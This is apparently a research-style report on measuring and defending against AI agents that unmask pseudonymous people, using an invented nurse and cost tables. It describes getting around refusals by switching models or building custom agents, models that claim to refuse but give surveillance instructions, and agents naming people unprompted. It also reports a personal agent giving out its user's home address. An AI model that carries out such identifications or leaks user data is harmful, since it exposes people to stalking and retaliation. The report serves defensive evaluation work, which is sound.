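Novices and investigators probably differ most in how well they judge whether a name is right. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 83% of the assisted novices tried to verify the models' answers, but those who reported complete confidence scored only about 45%. An evaluator can test this skill cheaply, without any searching, by giving each novice and investigator the same 40 results from an agent, with the evidence attached, and asking them to accept or reject each name. Ten of the names are wrong, and a few of those come with persuasive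 explanations.

If novices reject the wrong names as reliably as investigators do, levelling becomes much more plausible, and quietharbour has to worry about every colleague who has a grudge and a subscription to an AI agent. If novices accept most of the wrong names, an agent gives them many more names but not many more that can be trusted. Quietharbour would then have more to fear from an employer who hires one good investigator to go through the whole forum. The novices would be more of a danger to the nurse with the same bad knee, whom they could mistake for quietharbour.

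## Testing whether refusals and monitoring stop a determined attacker

Suppose quietharbour's ex-colleague asks a chatbot to identify her, and it refuses. The ex-colleague may then reword the request, try another company's chatbot or find a model that doesn't refuse, so the refusal alone doesn't show that the safeguard worked. A determined attacker is someone who, when blocked, tries again with a different tool, method or model. Evaluators should judge a safeguard by how much such an attacker ends up spending.

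### The cost after the attacker adapts

An attacker usually has several ways to get a name, each with its own cost per correct identification. A well-informed attacker chooses the cheapest. The effect of a safeguard is therefore

increase in cost = cheapest method with the safeguard ÷ cheapest method without it

In the earlier example of naming the writers of 100 accounts, the assistant cost $37 per target, including checking, and half the attempts succeeded, so each correct identification cost $74. Suppose the assistant refuses all such requests and the attacker switches to an open-weight model, which costs the same per target but succeeds only 45% of the time. Setting it up takes two hours, which adds $40 at the attacker's rate of $20 an hour. An attacker with one target spends $77 for a 45% chance of success, or about $171 per correct identification. An attacker with a hundred targets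 spends $3,740 and identifies 45 people correctly, at about $83 each.

The assistant's refusal rate is 100% in both cases, but the cost rises 2.3-fold for one attacker and 12% for the other. The time needed for set-up has a large effect on the cost for a single target:

| Situation | Cost with one target | Cost with 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant helps | $74 | $74 |
| The assistant refuses, and set-up takes 2 hours | $171 | $83 |
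| The assistant refuses, and set-up takes 20 hours | $971 | $91 |
| The attacker works by hand | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A novice who needs 20 hours to get an open-weight model working saves almost no time compared with investigating by hand. Refusals would protect quietharbour well against that person until somebody posts a ready-made tool that takes ten minutes to install. Evaluators should therefore measure set-up time with real novices and repeat the measurement when new tools appear.

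A high refusal rate may also add very little to the cost. Suppose a model refuses four requests in five at random, and each new attempt takes a minute. The attacker needs five attempts on average, so the refusals add four minutes per target, worth $1.33 of the attacker's time. The cost per correct identification rises from $74 to about $77.

Refusals protect more people when each target has a different attacker. In the earlier example of a large forum, about 135 members were worth at least $74 to an attacker. If each member has a separate attacker who must set up a model, only the 58 worth at least $171 are still worth pursuing, so refusals protect 77 people. If one attacker pursues all of them, about 120 are still worth pursuing, so refusals protect only 15.

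Some attackers will give up rather than adapt to refusals. Suppose 100 novices each have one target, and 50 would succeed with a helpful assistant. If refusals make 70 of the novices give up and the other 30 switch to the open-weight model, 13 or 14 succeed. The refusals protect about 36 people, though they do little to stop the attackers who persist. An evaluator should report how many attackers gave up as well as what the rest spent.

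### One model with four refusal rates

The most detailed refusal figures come from Chen and colleagues' May 2026 study of profiling. They gave each model the full name and main affiliation of each of 30 computer scientists who had consented, and recorded how often it declined to compile a profile. How often a model refused depended heavily on how they ran it.

| Setting | Refusal rate of the models tested | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
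|---|---|---|
| No web search | 0% to 97% | 70% |
| Web search | 0% for all five | Not tested |
| Web search with extended reasoning | 0% for all five | 0% |
| Deep research, a mode for long investigations | 0% for four of five | 100% |
| The researchers' own agent | 3% to 30% | 3% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request for a profile in deep research mode, but only one of 30 when it ran inside the researchers' agent. The agent searched for pages, discarded those that looked irrelevant, extracted facts from the rest and kept a running list that it could correct. With Gemini, it found an average of 96 facts about each scientist, 93% of them correct, in 21 minutes for less than $3. Human experts found 15 facts per scientist in 18 minutes, all of them correct.

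Scientists have unusually detailed public pages, so the researchers ran a second test on 30 volunteers with more varied backgrounds, this time using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The agent did not refuse to research any of them. It found 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them as correct.

A tool that never refuses can still be of little use to an attacker. Meta AI's deep research mode and DeepSeek V3 with web search never refused, but fewer than 1% of the facts Meta AI gave were correct, and only 3% of DeepSeek's were. Ranking products by refusals would make both look more dangerous than Gemini's deep research mode.

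In *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, Lin, Pi and colleagues asked Claude and ChatGPT's deep research mode to profile members of their own team, and both often declined. They give no counts, so their result can't be compared with Chen and colleagues' percentages. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Chen and colleagues tested neither assistant. In both studies, the researchers got around refusals by building their own agent. Lin and colleagues' agent compiled detailed profiles.

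Chatbots may also give advice on surveillance even if they won't carry it out. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) sent 55 plainly worded requests for help with surveillance to ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 (60%). Hussain read every reply and found that some announced a refusal and then gave detailed instructions, so software that counts phrases such as "I can't help with that" would overestimate the protection. The requests ranged from camera networks to censorship, and only 17 of the 110 prompts in the whole study concerned profiling, locating or deanonymising individuals, so the 60% isn't an estimate for deanonymisation.

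The models in Chen and colleagues' study are now old, but newer ones also identify people when asked directly. In Wen and Li's AgentDoxx tests, GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI released in July 2026, correctly named about 48% of the interviewees, so it carried out at least that share of the requests. The researchers ran the models with their own search tool rather than through a consumer app, and a company's app may refuse requests that its model carries out for a programmer.

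*Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) tested 16 models on police-style surveillance tasks in a simulated version of Allentown, Pennsylvania. The models included ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as well as the open-weight Kimi K3. All 16 scored 1.00 on a task called account resolution, in a table where scores run from −1 to 1. This suggests that an attacker who switched to an open-weight model would lose little on that task. But the task may have been too easy to separate the models, and models may be more willing to help in a simulated police investigation than to help a stranger with a grudge.

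Refusing to investigate strangers also doesn't stop an agent from revealing its own user's details. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes a Toronto man who let Muse, a personal agent Meta launched in September 2026, sell a keyboard for him. Muse agreed to a sale, and when the buyer simply asked where to collect the keyboard, it gave out the man's home address. The buyer came to the house late at night without the man's knowledge, and on the buyer's arrival Muse sent a message from the man's account saying he was there. Evaluators should therefore test what personal agents reveal about their users, though the incident doesn't show whether Muse would refuse to identify a pseudonymous account.

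### Instructing a model to protect privacy

A company that offers an agent can give the model standing instructions for every request. Wen and Li tested one such instruction, not to identify people, on 143 AgentDoxx interviews. They chose interviews in which at least one of 12 model configurations had already named the right person, so this set was easier than the full one. The instruction lowered average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%.

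The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest reasoning setting | 95.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini, lowest reasoning setting | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% |

An attacker who runs Kimi K3 can leave the instruction out, so the relevant figure for that attacker is 97.2%. If Terra refuses a request, the attacker could switch to Kimi without losing accuracy. The invented example assumed that switching would lower the success rate from 50% to 45%. If the rate stayed at 50%, the attacker with a hundred targets would pay $75 per correct identification after the refusal, $1 more than before.

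The instruction also affected what models wrote more than what they found. They withheld the name in 989 of 1,716 answers. In 37% of these, the model had retrieved the person's name during its search, and in 58% the answer still described the person in detail. One such answer gave a researcher's field, two institutions and the title of an unusual post. A user could probably identify the researcher from that description with little effort.

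Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 0% with the instruction, but Gemini retrieved the right name in 62% of the interviews and Terra in 18%. Gemini also described the identifying evidence in nearly every answer, while Terra left its answers empty. To measure this difference, an evaluator could give each answer that withholds a name to someone who hasn't read the interviews and allow them ten minutes to name the interviewee. Each correct name should count as an identification, with the ten minutes added to the cost.

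The models still named somebody in 727 answers. An accuracy of 21.6% corresponds to about 370 correct answers, so roughly half of the answers that named somebody gave only wrong names. A safeguard that reduces correct identifications may still leave many false accusations, so an evaluator should report both.

Chen and colleagues got a much worse result when they added a similar instruction to their agent. They tested four models at four stages of the work, and only GPT-4o blocked any requests, 6.9% of those at the last stage. That figure may be too high, because the researchers also counted badly formatted replies as successful defences. An investigation consists of many steps that each look innocent on their own.

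Agents can also identify people when nobody asks them to. Ko and colleagues built a test called InferLink that varies the kind of clue available, how much the attacker knows and whether the task mentions identification. Agents linked records to individuals even during harmless tasks, and did so more often when asked to. For example, a hospital manager with no hostile purpose might ask an agent to summarise complaints on a nurses' forum. If the agent adds that a writer called quietharbour appears to be a particular member of staff, that writer is no longer anonymous at work.

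A filter for hostile requests would miss this because there was no hostile request. Evaluators should also give agents ordinary work on pseudonymous text and count the names they reveal without being asked. Ko and colleagues tried adding a safety instruction, which reduced the problem but made the models refuse some legitimate work.

### Monitoring, usage limits and identity checks

A company can also monitor how each customer uses its models. A monitor that covers a whole series of requests can detect that they all concern one stranger, which may not be clear from any single request. It can also check what an agent retrieves and stop the agent before it shows the user a name.

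A monitor must act quickly to protect the first people an attacker targets. The best AgentDoxx configurations took less than five minutes per interview on average, so if a company closes an account the next day, an attacker with one target probably already has the name. An attacker with many targets loses the account but may need only another subscription. If, for example, each closure comes after 20 targets and costs the attacker $40 in time and fees, it adds $2 per target and raises the cost per correct identification from $74 to $78.

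Faster intervention means relying on automatic decisions, which will often be wrong if hostile requests are rare. Suppose one in a hundred requests about a person is hostile, and a monitor flags 90% of the hostile requests and 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it correctly flags 9,000 and wrongly flags 9,900. Reviewing all 18,900 at five minutes each would take 1,575 hours. If the company blocks them all without review, it blocks more innocent requests than hostile ones.

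Companies' misuse reports show that monitoring sometimes works, but they are little help in estimating how often. According to Hussain, OpenAI announced in February 2025 that it had banned accounts it linked to China. The users asked ChatGPT to help fix code for a tool that would search social media for human rights protests and pass the results to Chinese authorities. They also used it to write sales pitches and translate announcements of protests. The case is good evidence that OpenAI can detect an organised operation, but we can't tell from it how many similar operations OpenAI missed, or whether these users continued with another model.

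A provider could measure its detection rate by having testers try to identify consenting volunteers without telling the monitoring team. It could then publish the share of testers it caught, how many names they had obtained before being caught, and how often it interrupted ordinary customers. No provider appears to have published such figures for deanonymisation.

Social media companies have a different role because they hold much of the data and increasingly offer AI search. Chen and colleagues reviewed the policies of ten large platforms and found that half explicitly use what people publish as material for AI models to draw on. When the researchers reported privacy problems to the affected platforms, some didn't reply and others only confirmed receipt. Two asked for details, and one of them said it intended to address the issue.

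**Usage limits**, like late account closures, don't stop an attacker with one target. A limit of five investigations a day wouldn't have stopped HKLeaks either, since the site listed only four or five people a day. A limit of one a day would have forced its operators to use five accounts. At $20 a month each, the four extra accounts would have added 60 cents per target. A limit won't have much effect on an organisation that can keep opening accounts.

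Websites can also limit how much any visitor reads. The Decoder mentions restricting access to user data and detecting automated copying as possible countermeasures, but adds that effective ones are hard to find. These measures are more useful against attacks on many users than against attacks on one. An attacker who wants to match LinkedIn profiles against all 89,000 users of a forum has to copy the whole forum, which the website might notice. An agent that reads only quietharbour's posts is hard to distinguish from a person reading them.

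**Identity checks** make both account closures and usage limits harder to avoid. They can also deter an attacker by making punishment more likely. Suppose a check creates a 1% chance that someone who names a stranger will later face $10,000 in legal costs and lost wages. The expected cost per attempt then rises by $100, from $37 to $137, and the expected cost per correct identification rises from $74 to $274.

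But an attacker with one target can still use the open-weight model, so the cost rises only to $171. No refusal, limit or check that a provider applies to its own customers can raise an attacker's cost above that of the cheapest alternative elsewhere. The checks also require honest customers to give up some of their own anonymity. A person hiding from a violent partner might reasonably refuse to send a passport to an AI company, and a stolen list of customers and the people they had investigated would be very useful to a doxxer.

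A safeguard can raise the ceiling only if it affects open-weight models too. Users of these models still need search engines, face search and people-search brokers, and Wen and Li found that getting the right name into the search results was the hardest part of the task. Checks by the companies that sell search results to agents might therefore protect people better than refusals by the models. Nobody appears to have measured this, but an evaluator could remove one search service at a time from an open-weight agent and record how much its cost per correct identification rises.

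### Testing before release

Wen and Li want AI companies to test whether a model can re-identify people before releasing the model. According to 爱范儿, Paleka and colleagues similarly want companies to assess a model's ability to carry out intrusive investigations of private people, just as they assess its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

A useful pre-release test would have to give testers time to adapt to the safeguards. The company could give experienced testers 40 hours to find the cheapest way to obtain names with all the safeguards switched on. The testers would then try their best method on new volunteers, because they might otherwise succeed only through what they had learned about particular people while looking for ways around the safeguards. Novices should get the same opportunity, since many may give up where an expert would continue.

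The company then needs four figures, as in this invented example for an attacker with a hundred targets:

| Measurement | Cost per correct identification |
|---|---|
| Cheapest model already available | $83 |
| New model without safeguards | $30 |
| New model with safeguards, before the testers adapt | No names obtained |
| New model with safeguards, after the testers adapt | $60 |

The safeguards double the cost of using the new model, but releasing it still reduces the lowest available price from $83 to $60. A company that reported only the third row would appear to have solved the problem, and reporting only the doubling would conceal that the release left attackers better off.

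Testing is even more important for open-weight models because a company can't recall one after people have downloaded it. A company that discovers a weakness in a model it hosts can add a monitor or change what the model refuses. For open weights, the cost measured without safeguards is probably the better guide to what an attacker will eventually pay, since users choose the model's instructions and can modify the model.

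The result also goes out of date quickly. Wen and Li describe the progress from GPT-4.1 Mini in April 2025 to GPT-5.6 Terra in July 2026 as a qualitative change in the ability to re-identify people. A new search tool can have a similar effect without any change to the model. Companies should therefore keep a set of secret targets and repeat the test whenever they release a new model or add tools.

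### People with good reasons to ask

Some investigations that involve identifying people deserve help. Indicator's *How researchers identified over 400 people in the Epstein files* describes one in which researchers used face search services and their own simple software to identify people in documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. An assistant that refused all identity questions would be of little use for work like this. But people in such files may be victims or bystanders, so identifying them can do harm even when the purpose is good.

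Someone checking for fraud often has a narrow question. For example, a tenant about to send a deposit may want to know whether the landlord owns the flat. An assistant could confirm this from a public register without revealing where the landlord lives or who is in his family. To test whether a safeguard makes this distinction, evaluators can pair requests about the same person, one for the fact that a legitimate user needs and another for details that would mainly help a stalker.

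Tracing a harasser is much harder to handle. A woman receiving threats from an unnamed account and quietharbour's ex-colleague both want to know who is behind an account. Both may say they are victims, and the assistant can't easily check. If it gives the woman a wrong name, she may accuse a stranger or feel safe from the person who is actually threatening her. The assistant could help her preserve the messages and report them to the platform and the police, who can request account records. If neither responds, this would be a poor substitute for a name.

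Refusals already affect people who have done nothing wrong. Lin and colleagues' assistants refused to profile researchers who had agreed to it, presumably because an assistant can't confirm consent from a chat. *TOOLSMITH* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave models extra tools for answering questions about pictures. GPT-5's score improved less than a smaller open-weight model's, which the researchers attribute partly to refusals on privacy grounds. People may also want to investigate themselves. In Chen and colleagues' second study, 75% of the volunteers found information that somebody had published without their consent, and 80% supported this kind of check.

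The number of legitimate users turned away for each person protected depends on how many ask for each attacker. Of the 100 novices described earlier, 70 gave up when the assistant refused. If, for every novice, 99 other people ask a similar question for a good reason, refusing protects about 36 people and turns away 9,900 legitimate users, or roughly 270 for each person protected. If only one other person asks for every novice, it turns away fewer than three for each person protected. No provider appears to have published the real ratio. The harms also differ in severity. A refused tenant can look up the register by hand, while someone whose address reaches a stalker may have to move house.

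Legitimate users may also be less willing or able than attackers to work around a refusal. A doxxer can switch to an open-weight model, but a journalist whose employer has approved only one assistant may not be able to. An evaluator should therefore give legitimate users the same test as attackers, measuring how much longer their work takes after a refusal and how many abandon it.

According to 爱范儿, 42% of the volunteers who read dossiers about themselves favoured refusal, 14% favoured help, and 44% chose neither. They had just seen what an agent could find out about them, so they understood the risk better than most survey respondents would. But they answered as targets of an investigation, and fraud investigators or harassment victims might have answered differently. The question was also about profiling, and the volunteers might be less strict about a request to name an anonymous harasser.

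## Testing redaction, decoys, data removal and law

Quietharbour can't control which requests an AI company refuses, but she can remove details from her posts before publishing them, add false ones or have old records deleted. The law may also punish anyone who exposes her. Unlike refusals, these protections still apply when the attacker switches to an open-weight model. Evaluators should judge them the same way as refusals, by how much a correct identification costs after the attacker has adapted.

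### Masking names

Text is usually anonymised with software that finds and masks names, places, organisations and dates. Wen and Li ran Presidio, a Microsoft tool of this kind, on the 143 AgentDoxx interviews they had used to test privacy instructions. At least one of the 12 model configurations still identified the interviewee in 85.3% of the masked interviews. Kimi K3 alone identified 85.3%, so the true combined figure is higher if any other model identified an interviewee Kimi K3 missed.

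Masking fails because most of the identifying information is in ordinary phrases. If quietharbour writes that she is on her fifth winter of working nights and that her knee won't survive the club relay, there is no name to mask.

Wen and Li also tested three stronger edits. In the first, a language model paraphrased the masked text. In the second, a model found each known fact about the person in the interview and replaced it with a plausible false one, so that a nurse in Leeds might become a nurse in Hull. In the third, a model read the attackers' searches and reasoning and marked the phrases that gave people away. Wen and Li then trained a small open-weight model to find such phrases in new interviews and redacted what it found.

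| Edit | Characters changed | Average accuracy | Best attacker's accuracy | Rise in cost per correct name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% | None |
| Names and entities masked | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% | 14% |
| Masked, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% | 48% |
| False details | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% | 72% |
| Redaction by the trained model | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% | 74% |

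The last column assumes that every attempt costs the same and that the attacker uses whichever model is most accurate after the edit. False details cut average accuracy by more than half, but they raise that attacker's cost per correct name by only 72%, which would take the $74 used in earlier examples to about $127.

False details stopped every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews. On many of the others, the model had changed a fact in one passage but left a hint of the original in another. Several attackers noticed the contradictions, assumed they were transcription errors and kept the candidate who fitted the remaining facts. An attacker who suspects false details can look for someone who matches most, rather than all, of the description.

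The model that inserted the false details had a list of true facts about each person. Quietharbour knows these facts about herself, but a company publishing 1,250 interviews does not have such a list for its interviewees. The edit also makes the text untrue. Someone studying hospitals in Leeds would miss her interview, and someone studying Hull would include it by mistake.

### Scoring the risk that remains

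Developers have usually scored anonymisation tools by the share of identifying details they remove, which treats all details as equally revealing. Suppose a text gives a woman's state (Wyoming), birth date, occupation (nurse), sex, race and marital status. If a tool removes the last three details, the remaining description probably fits only her, because about 20 people in Wyoming share any given birth date and probably only one of them is a nurse. A tool that removes only the birth date would score a third as high but protect her far better, because the remaining description fits thousands of people.

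Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, measure the remaining risk instead. They took 100 profiles from US census data, choosing people whom five facts would almost always single out. They added an invented name, phone number or other direct identifier to each, and had GPT-4.1 write a conversation that mentioned these details. Each tool then anonymised the text, and GPT-4.1 tried to infer the details from what was left. The scoring has three steps:

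1. If the attacker recovers a direct identifier, such as a phone number, the risk is 1.
2. Otherwise, the risk is the estimated probability of picking the right person out of the US population, using only the facts the attacker inferred correctly. If four people share those facts, the risk is one in four.
3. A risk above 0.2 counts as a successful re-identification. This roughly means that fewer than five people fit the description.

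On average, the tools left 44% of people identifiable when the text stated the details in a standard form, and 69% when it used an unusual form, such as slang or a partly masked number. When the text only hinted at the details, 28% remained identifiable, compared with 32% without anonymisation. The rate was low even without anonymisation because GPT-4.1, the attacker, missed most of the hints. A better attacker might catch them.

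Krčo and colleagues kept GPT-4.1 as the attacker partly because GPT-5 often refused to guess people's attributes. Testing with a model that refuses would make every anonymisation tool look more effective than it is.

The choice of tool also depends on the language. Presidio left 48% of people identifiable in a set of English texts, but 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. GPT-4.1 with a short instruction left about a quarter identifiable in all three languages.

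A small error rate adds up over a long posting history. When a text contained one direct identifier, GPT-4.1 missed it about 1% of the time. If the errors were independent, someone who ran 100 such posts through it would have a 63% chance of at least one missed identifier.

RAT-Bench's attacker doesn't search the web, so the score measures how distinctive a person is instead of how easily an agent could find them. The score may overstate the risk, because no public list gives every American's birth date, occupation and marital status. It may also understate the risk, because it draws on nine census attributes, which leave out other identifying details such as a bad knee or a race time.

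### Rewriting until the attack fails

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced adversarial anonymisation, which tests and rewrites a text before publication. A language model infers what it can about the writer, such as age, job and town, and then a model rewrites the passages that gave those facts away. The two steps repeat until the model can infer nothing more. Staab and colleagues tested 13 models and found that this method protected people better than commercial anonymisers did and kept the text more useful.

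The method depends heavily on knowing which facts to hide. Krčo and colleagues ran it with different lists and measured the share of people who were still identifiable:

| Facts the anonymiser looked for | Stated in standard form | Stated in unusual form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 that the benchmark uses | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Five of the 15, chosen at random | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| Presidio's general list | 56% | 84% | 26% |
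| No anonymisation | 100% | 98% | 32% |

Quietharbour would probably think to hide her town and age, but she might not think to remove her mention of the closed bridge, because she doesn't know that a newsletter mentions it next to her name.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tries to solve this with AURA, a system that first has a model with web search read each interview and list the details that could reveal the speaker. AURA uses web search only for this step, once per interview, because it is slow and expensive. It then runs the loop of attack and rewriting, but only to find the risky phrases. It generates several replacements for those phrases, leaves the rest of the original text unchanged, and chooses the version that reveals least. If two versions are equally safe, it keeps the one that preserves more meaning.

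They tested AURA on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews for which an agent had already found a convincing match. To measure the loss of meaning, they listed 4,758 pairs, each linking a fact about the interviewee to something the interviewee had said, and checked how many a reader could still recover. The table shows the results against GPT-5.4-mini, which identified the most people overall of the three attackers.

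| Method | Interviewees identified, out of 53 | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with a short instruction | 18 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' method | 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, using an open-weight model | 7 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement, loosest setting | 10 | 59.3% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

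The random replacement in the last two rows is a form of differential privacy, which adds enough noise to put a mathematical limit on what the text can reveal. The strictest setting protected everyone but destroyed the text. Someone like quietharbour could run AURA's open-weight version on her own computer, without sending her original posts to a company.

Almost all the meaning AURA lost was biographical. It kept about 97% of what the interviewees had said about their work and opinions, but versions with a fixed list of eight attributes lost at least a quarter of the facts about the interviewees themselves. That loss would barely affect a count of how many people distrust a new tool, but a researcher comparing night nurses with day nurses might have to discard the data. Removing such facts would also weaken Quietharbour's complaint about night staffing, which is convincing because she works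 nights.

Seven out of 53 is also an uncertain measure of the protection, because with so few interviews the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 25%. The other two attacking models each identified two people, so somebody who tried all three would have found between seven and 11. None of the three was among the strongest in the AgentDoxx tests. Once a text is published, an attacker can save a copy and try again with a newer model, and the protection on that copy can't be improved. Li and colleagues accept that their results don't establish protection against future attackers.

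AURA also leaves most of the writer's sentences unchanged. Some models can now recognise authors by style, and they could still name a writer who has published a lot elsewhere. Evaluators should therefore include a style-based attack in any test of anonymised text.

### Decoys

People who can't remove true information about themselves online may try adding false information. Paleka and colleagues tried this with one volunteer, according to 爱范儿, planting several reversible false details online. They thanked a nonexistent girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, gave a wrong birth year and home town on social media profiles, and slightly changed the internship dates on the volunteer's LinkedIn page.

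The agent compared these details with other sources and noted in its dossier that the volunteer was deliberately obscuring their traces. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, and checking her used about 5% more of the budget, or $5 on a typical $100 dossier. The decoys may even have helped an attacker, because a suspicious employer who reads that somebody is hiding their tracks knows where to look.

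One case can show that an agent is able to see through decoys, but not how often it would. Decoys that worked for 90% of people would still fail in one single-person test out of ten. The several decoys weren't independent tests, because they all concerned one person and noticing one false date could make an agent doubt the others. They were also small changes to the profile of someone whose name the agent already had. The AgentDoxx results suggest that false details may do more to protect a pseudonymous account, where the attacker has little else to compare them with.

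A trial could recruit 60 volunteers, plant decoys about a randomly chosen half of them and give the agent the same budget for each person. At $70 per person, running the agent would cost $4,200. The evaluator should record how many questions the agent gets right, how much it spends and how often it reports a decoy as true. The decoys should vary in quality, because a false home town on one profile is easier to dismiss than one repeated on several old pages.

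The trial should also count how many strangers the agent names. A decoy that makes quietharbour look like a physiotherapist in another town protects her by casting suspicion on a real physiotherapist there. Decoys that lead to nobody, such as an invented employer, are safer. Volunteers would also have to accept some risk, since a recruiter who finds two sets of internship dates may conclude that the applicant lied.

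### Deleting traces and opting out

Deleting an old account keeps a clue from the agent if the account held the only copy. Otherwise, the agent may find the clue in a web archive, a screenshot or a stolen database that no deletion request can reach. According to Antipov, some of the most unexpected findings of Paleka and colleagues' agent came from technical metadata, old publications and posts by relatives or acquaintances.

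The volunteer whose address the agent worked out from a family email domain could not have removed that clue on their own. The whole family would have had to change email addresses, and the old addresses would still appear in past messages and leaked contact lists.

People-search brokers are a more promising target for data removal because they sell the information a stalker wants and many accept opt-out requests. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, tested seven paid removal services in 2024 with a few dozen volunteers. After four months, the services had removed only about 35% of the volunteers' listings. Opting out by hand removed about 70%.

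Even a 70% removal rate gives limited protection, because an attacker needs only one listing. Suppose ten brokers list quietharbour's address and each removal has an independent 70% chance of success. The chance that all ten listings disappear is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. A novice who checks one site and gives up would fail 70% of the time, while an agent that checks all ten, for perhaps a few cents more, would find the address about 97% of the time.

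Kanary's *Poisoning the Well* (August 2026) reports that refusals of removal requests are becoming more common. Kanary, which sells data removal, has sent over 5 million requests since 2020. It has noticed data collectors reclassifying themselves as identity-verification or fraud-detection companies, which it says helps them get around new privacy rules. Kanary is now experimenting with decoys, so it has a commercial reason to say that opting out isn't enough. The number of requests it has sent also doesn't show how many succeeded.

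Since January 2026, California residents have been able to use the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform to send a single deletion request to every registered data broker, of which there are more than 500, instead of contacting each one separately. The law required brokers to begin processing requests on 1 August 2026 and to check for new ones at least every 45 days, so that they also delete information they have collected again. The penalty is $200 per request for each day of delay, so a broker that ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days could owe $6 million.

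That is a strong incentive for a registered company with assets in California, but it has no effect on someone selling leaked data on Telegram. The law also exempts much of the data that comes from public records. An attacker can read those records directly, and agents have made that kind of work cheap. Residents of other states can't use the platform.

To measure how much harder opt-outs make a person to find, rather than only whether listings were deleted, an evaluator could run the same agent on 40 volunteers, opt a random half of them out of every broker that accepts requests, and run the agent again three months later. The half without opt-outs would show how much the results change for other reasons, such as a better search index. At $70 per volunteer per round, the two rounds would cost $5,600. If the agent still finds the opted-out volunteers' addresses but spends $12 more on each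 than it does for the other half, the opt-outs have raised the cost of finding an address by $12.

### Limits on bulk access

Limits on how much each visitor can read mainly hinder attackers who need to copy a whole site. If a forum with 89,000 users let each visitor read 500 users' data a day, one visitor would need 178 days to copy it all. An attacker with 178 accounts could finish in a day, so the protection depends on how hard new accounts are to get and how quickly the site detects them.

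Researchers and hobbyists have shared large archives of public Reddit and Hacker News posts for years, so a limit introduced now would cover only future posts.

### Laws against doxxing

Legal penalties can deter attackers in a way that an AI model's refusals can't, because the penalties apply whichever tool the attacker uses. Doxxing laws differ mainly in what an attacker must have done to break them.

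| Place | Conduct the law covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, since October 2021 | Disclosing personal data without consent, with intent to harm or recklessness about it | Two years and HK$100,000; five years and HK$1 million if harm follows |
| Netherlands, since January 2024 | Obtaining or spreading someone's data in order to frighten them, seriously harass them or hinder their work | Two years, more if the victim has certain public roles |
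| Australia, since December 2024 | Publishing personal data online in a menacing or harassing way | Six years; seven if the attacker targets a group by race, religion or similar |

The Dutch law is the most relevant to agents because it also covers obtaining the data. In principle, police could act against a stalker who has compiled a dossier without publishing it, but they would have to learn that the dossier exists and prove what the stalker meant to do with it.

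The United States has no general federal offence of doxxing. California makes it a crime to publish someone's details electronically to frighten them or provoke harassment, while Illinois lets victims sue. Laws such as New Jersey's Daniel's Law let judges, police officers and some other officials demand the removal of their home addresses. Much of the campaign against Charlie Kirk's critics would be hard to prosecute under such laws, because its organisers mostly republished what people had written under their own names.

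Hong Kong has the most enforcement experience. By the end of 2024, its privacy commissioner had issued about 2,000 orders to online platforms covering some 30,000 doxxing messages, and reported that platforms had complied with more than nine in ten. The compliance rate measures how well the city gets posts removed after publication, which limits the harm but doesn't prevent the identification. It is weaker evidence that the law deters doxxing, because the protests had ended before the law took effect and any fall in doxxing might have happened anyway.

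The first person jailed under the new offence in Hong Kong was a man who had published his former girlfriend's details, and he received eight months. Ex-partners and colleagues are the easiest attackers to catch, since the victim can often guess who did it. The operators of HKLeaks, which stopped before the law existed, were never identified, and an organisation with a state's support may have no reason to fear prosecution in Hong Kong.

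If a novice in Hong Kong who publishes a name has a 1% chance of paying the HK$100,000 fine (about US$12,800), the expected fine is $128, which is more than the $74 it cost to find the name in the earlier example. Someone who reposts the name as part of a crowd might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fined, which makes the expected fine $1.28. For an attacker who finds the name and tells nobody, the expected fine is almost zero.

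### Rules on compiling public data

Data-protection law can apply before anyone publishes anything. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs a legal basis to collect personal data, even from public pages. An employer in the EU that used an agent to unmask the forum's nurses could face a fine, a claim for damages and an order to delete the results. The regulation doesn't cover purely personal or household activity, so it offers little protection against someone who compiles a dossier for private use.

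California's main privacy law is much weaker on this point, because it excludes most lawfully public information. Paleka and colleagues warn that, without legal limits, AI gives governments and others unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy.

The cost of deanonymisation also matters legally under the GDPR. As Krčo and colleagues explain, data counts as anonymous under the regulation only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the people in it. Organisations should consider how much money and time identification would take. A set of interviews that was anonymous when identifying each person cost $1,000 might therefore become personal data when it costs $74, without any change to the text. In its guidance, the UK regulator already asks organisations to consider how a motivated intruder could use language models.

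Fines have an uncertain effect on companies abroad. The Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024 for building its face database without a legal basis, after regulators in several other countries had also fined it. Clearview replied that it has no business in the EU and is not subject to the GDPR. The law should deter a hospital in Rotterdam far more, because the hospital can't make that argument.

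### The protections against four attackers

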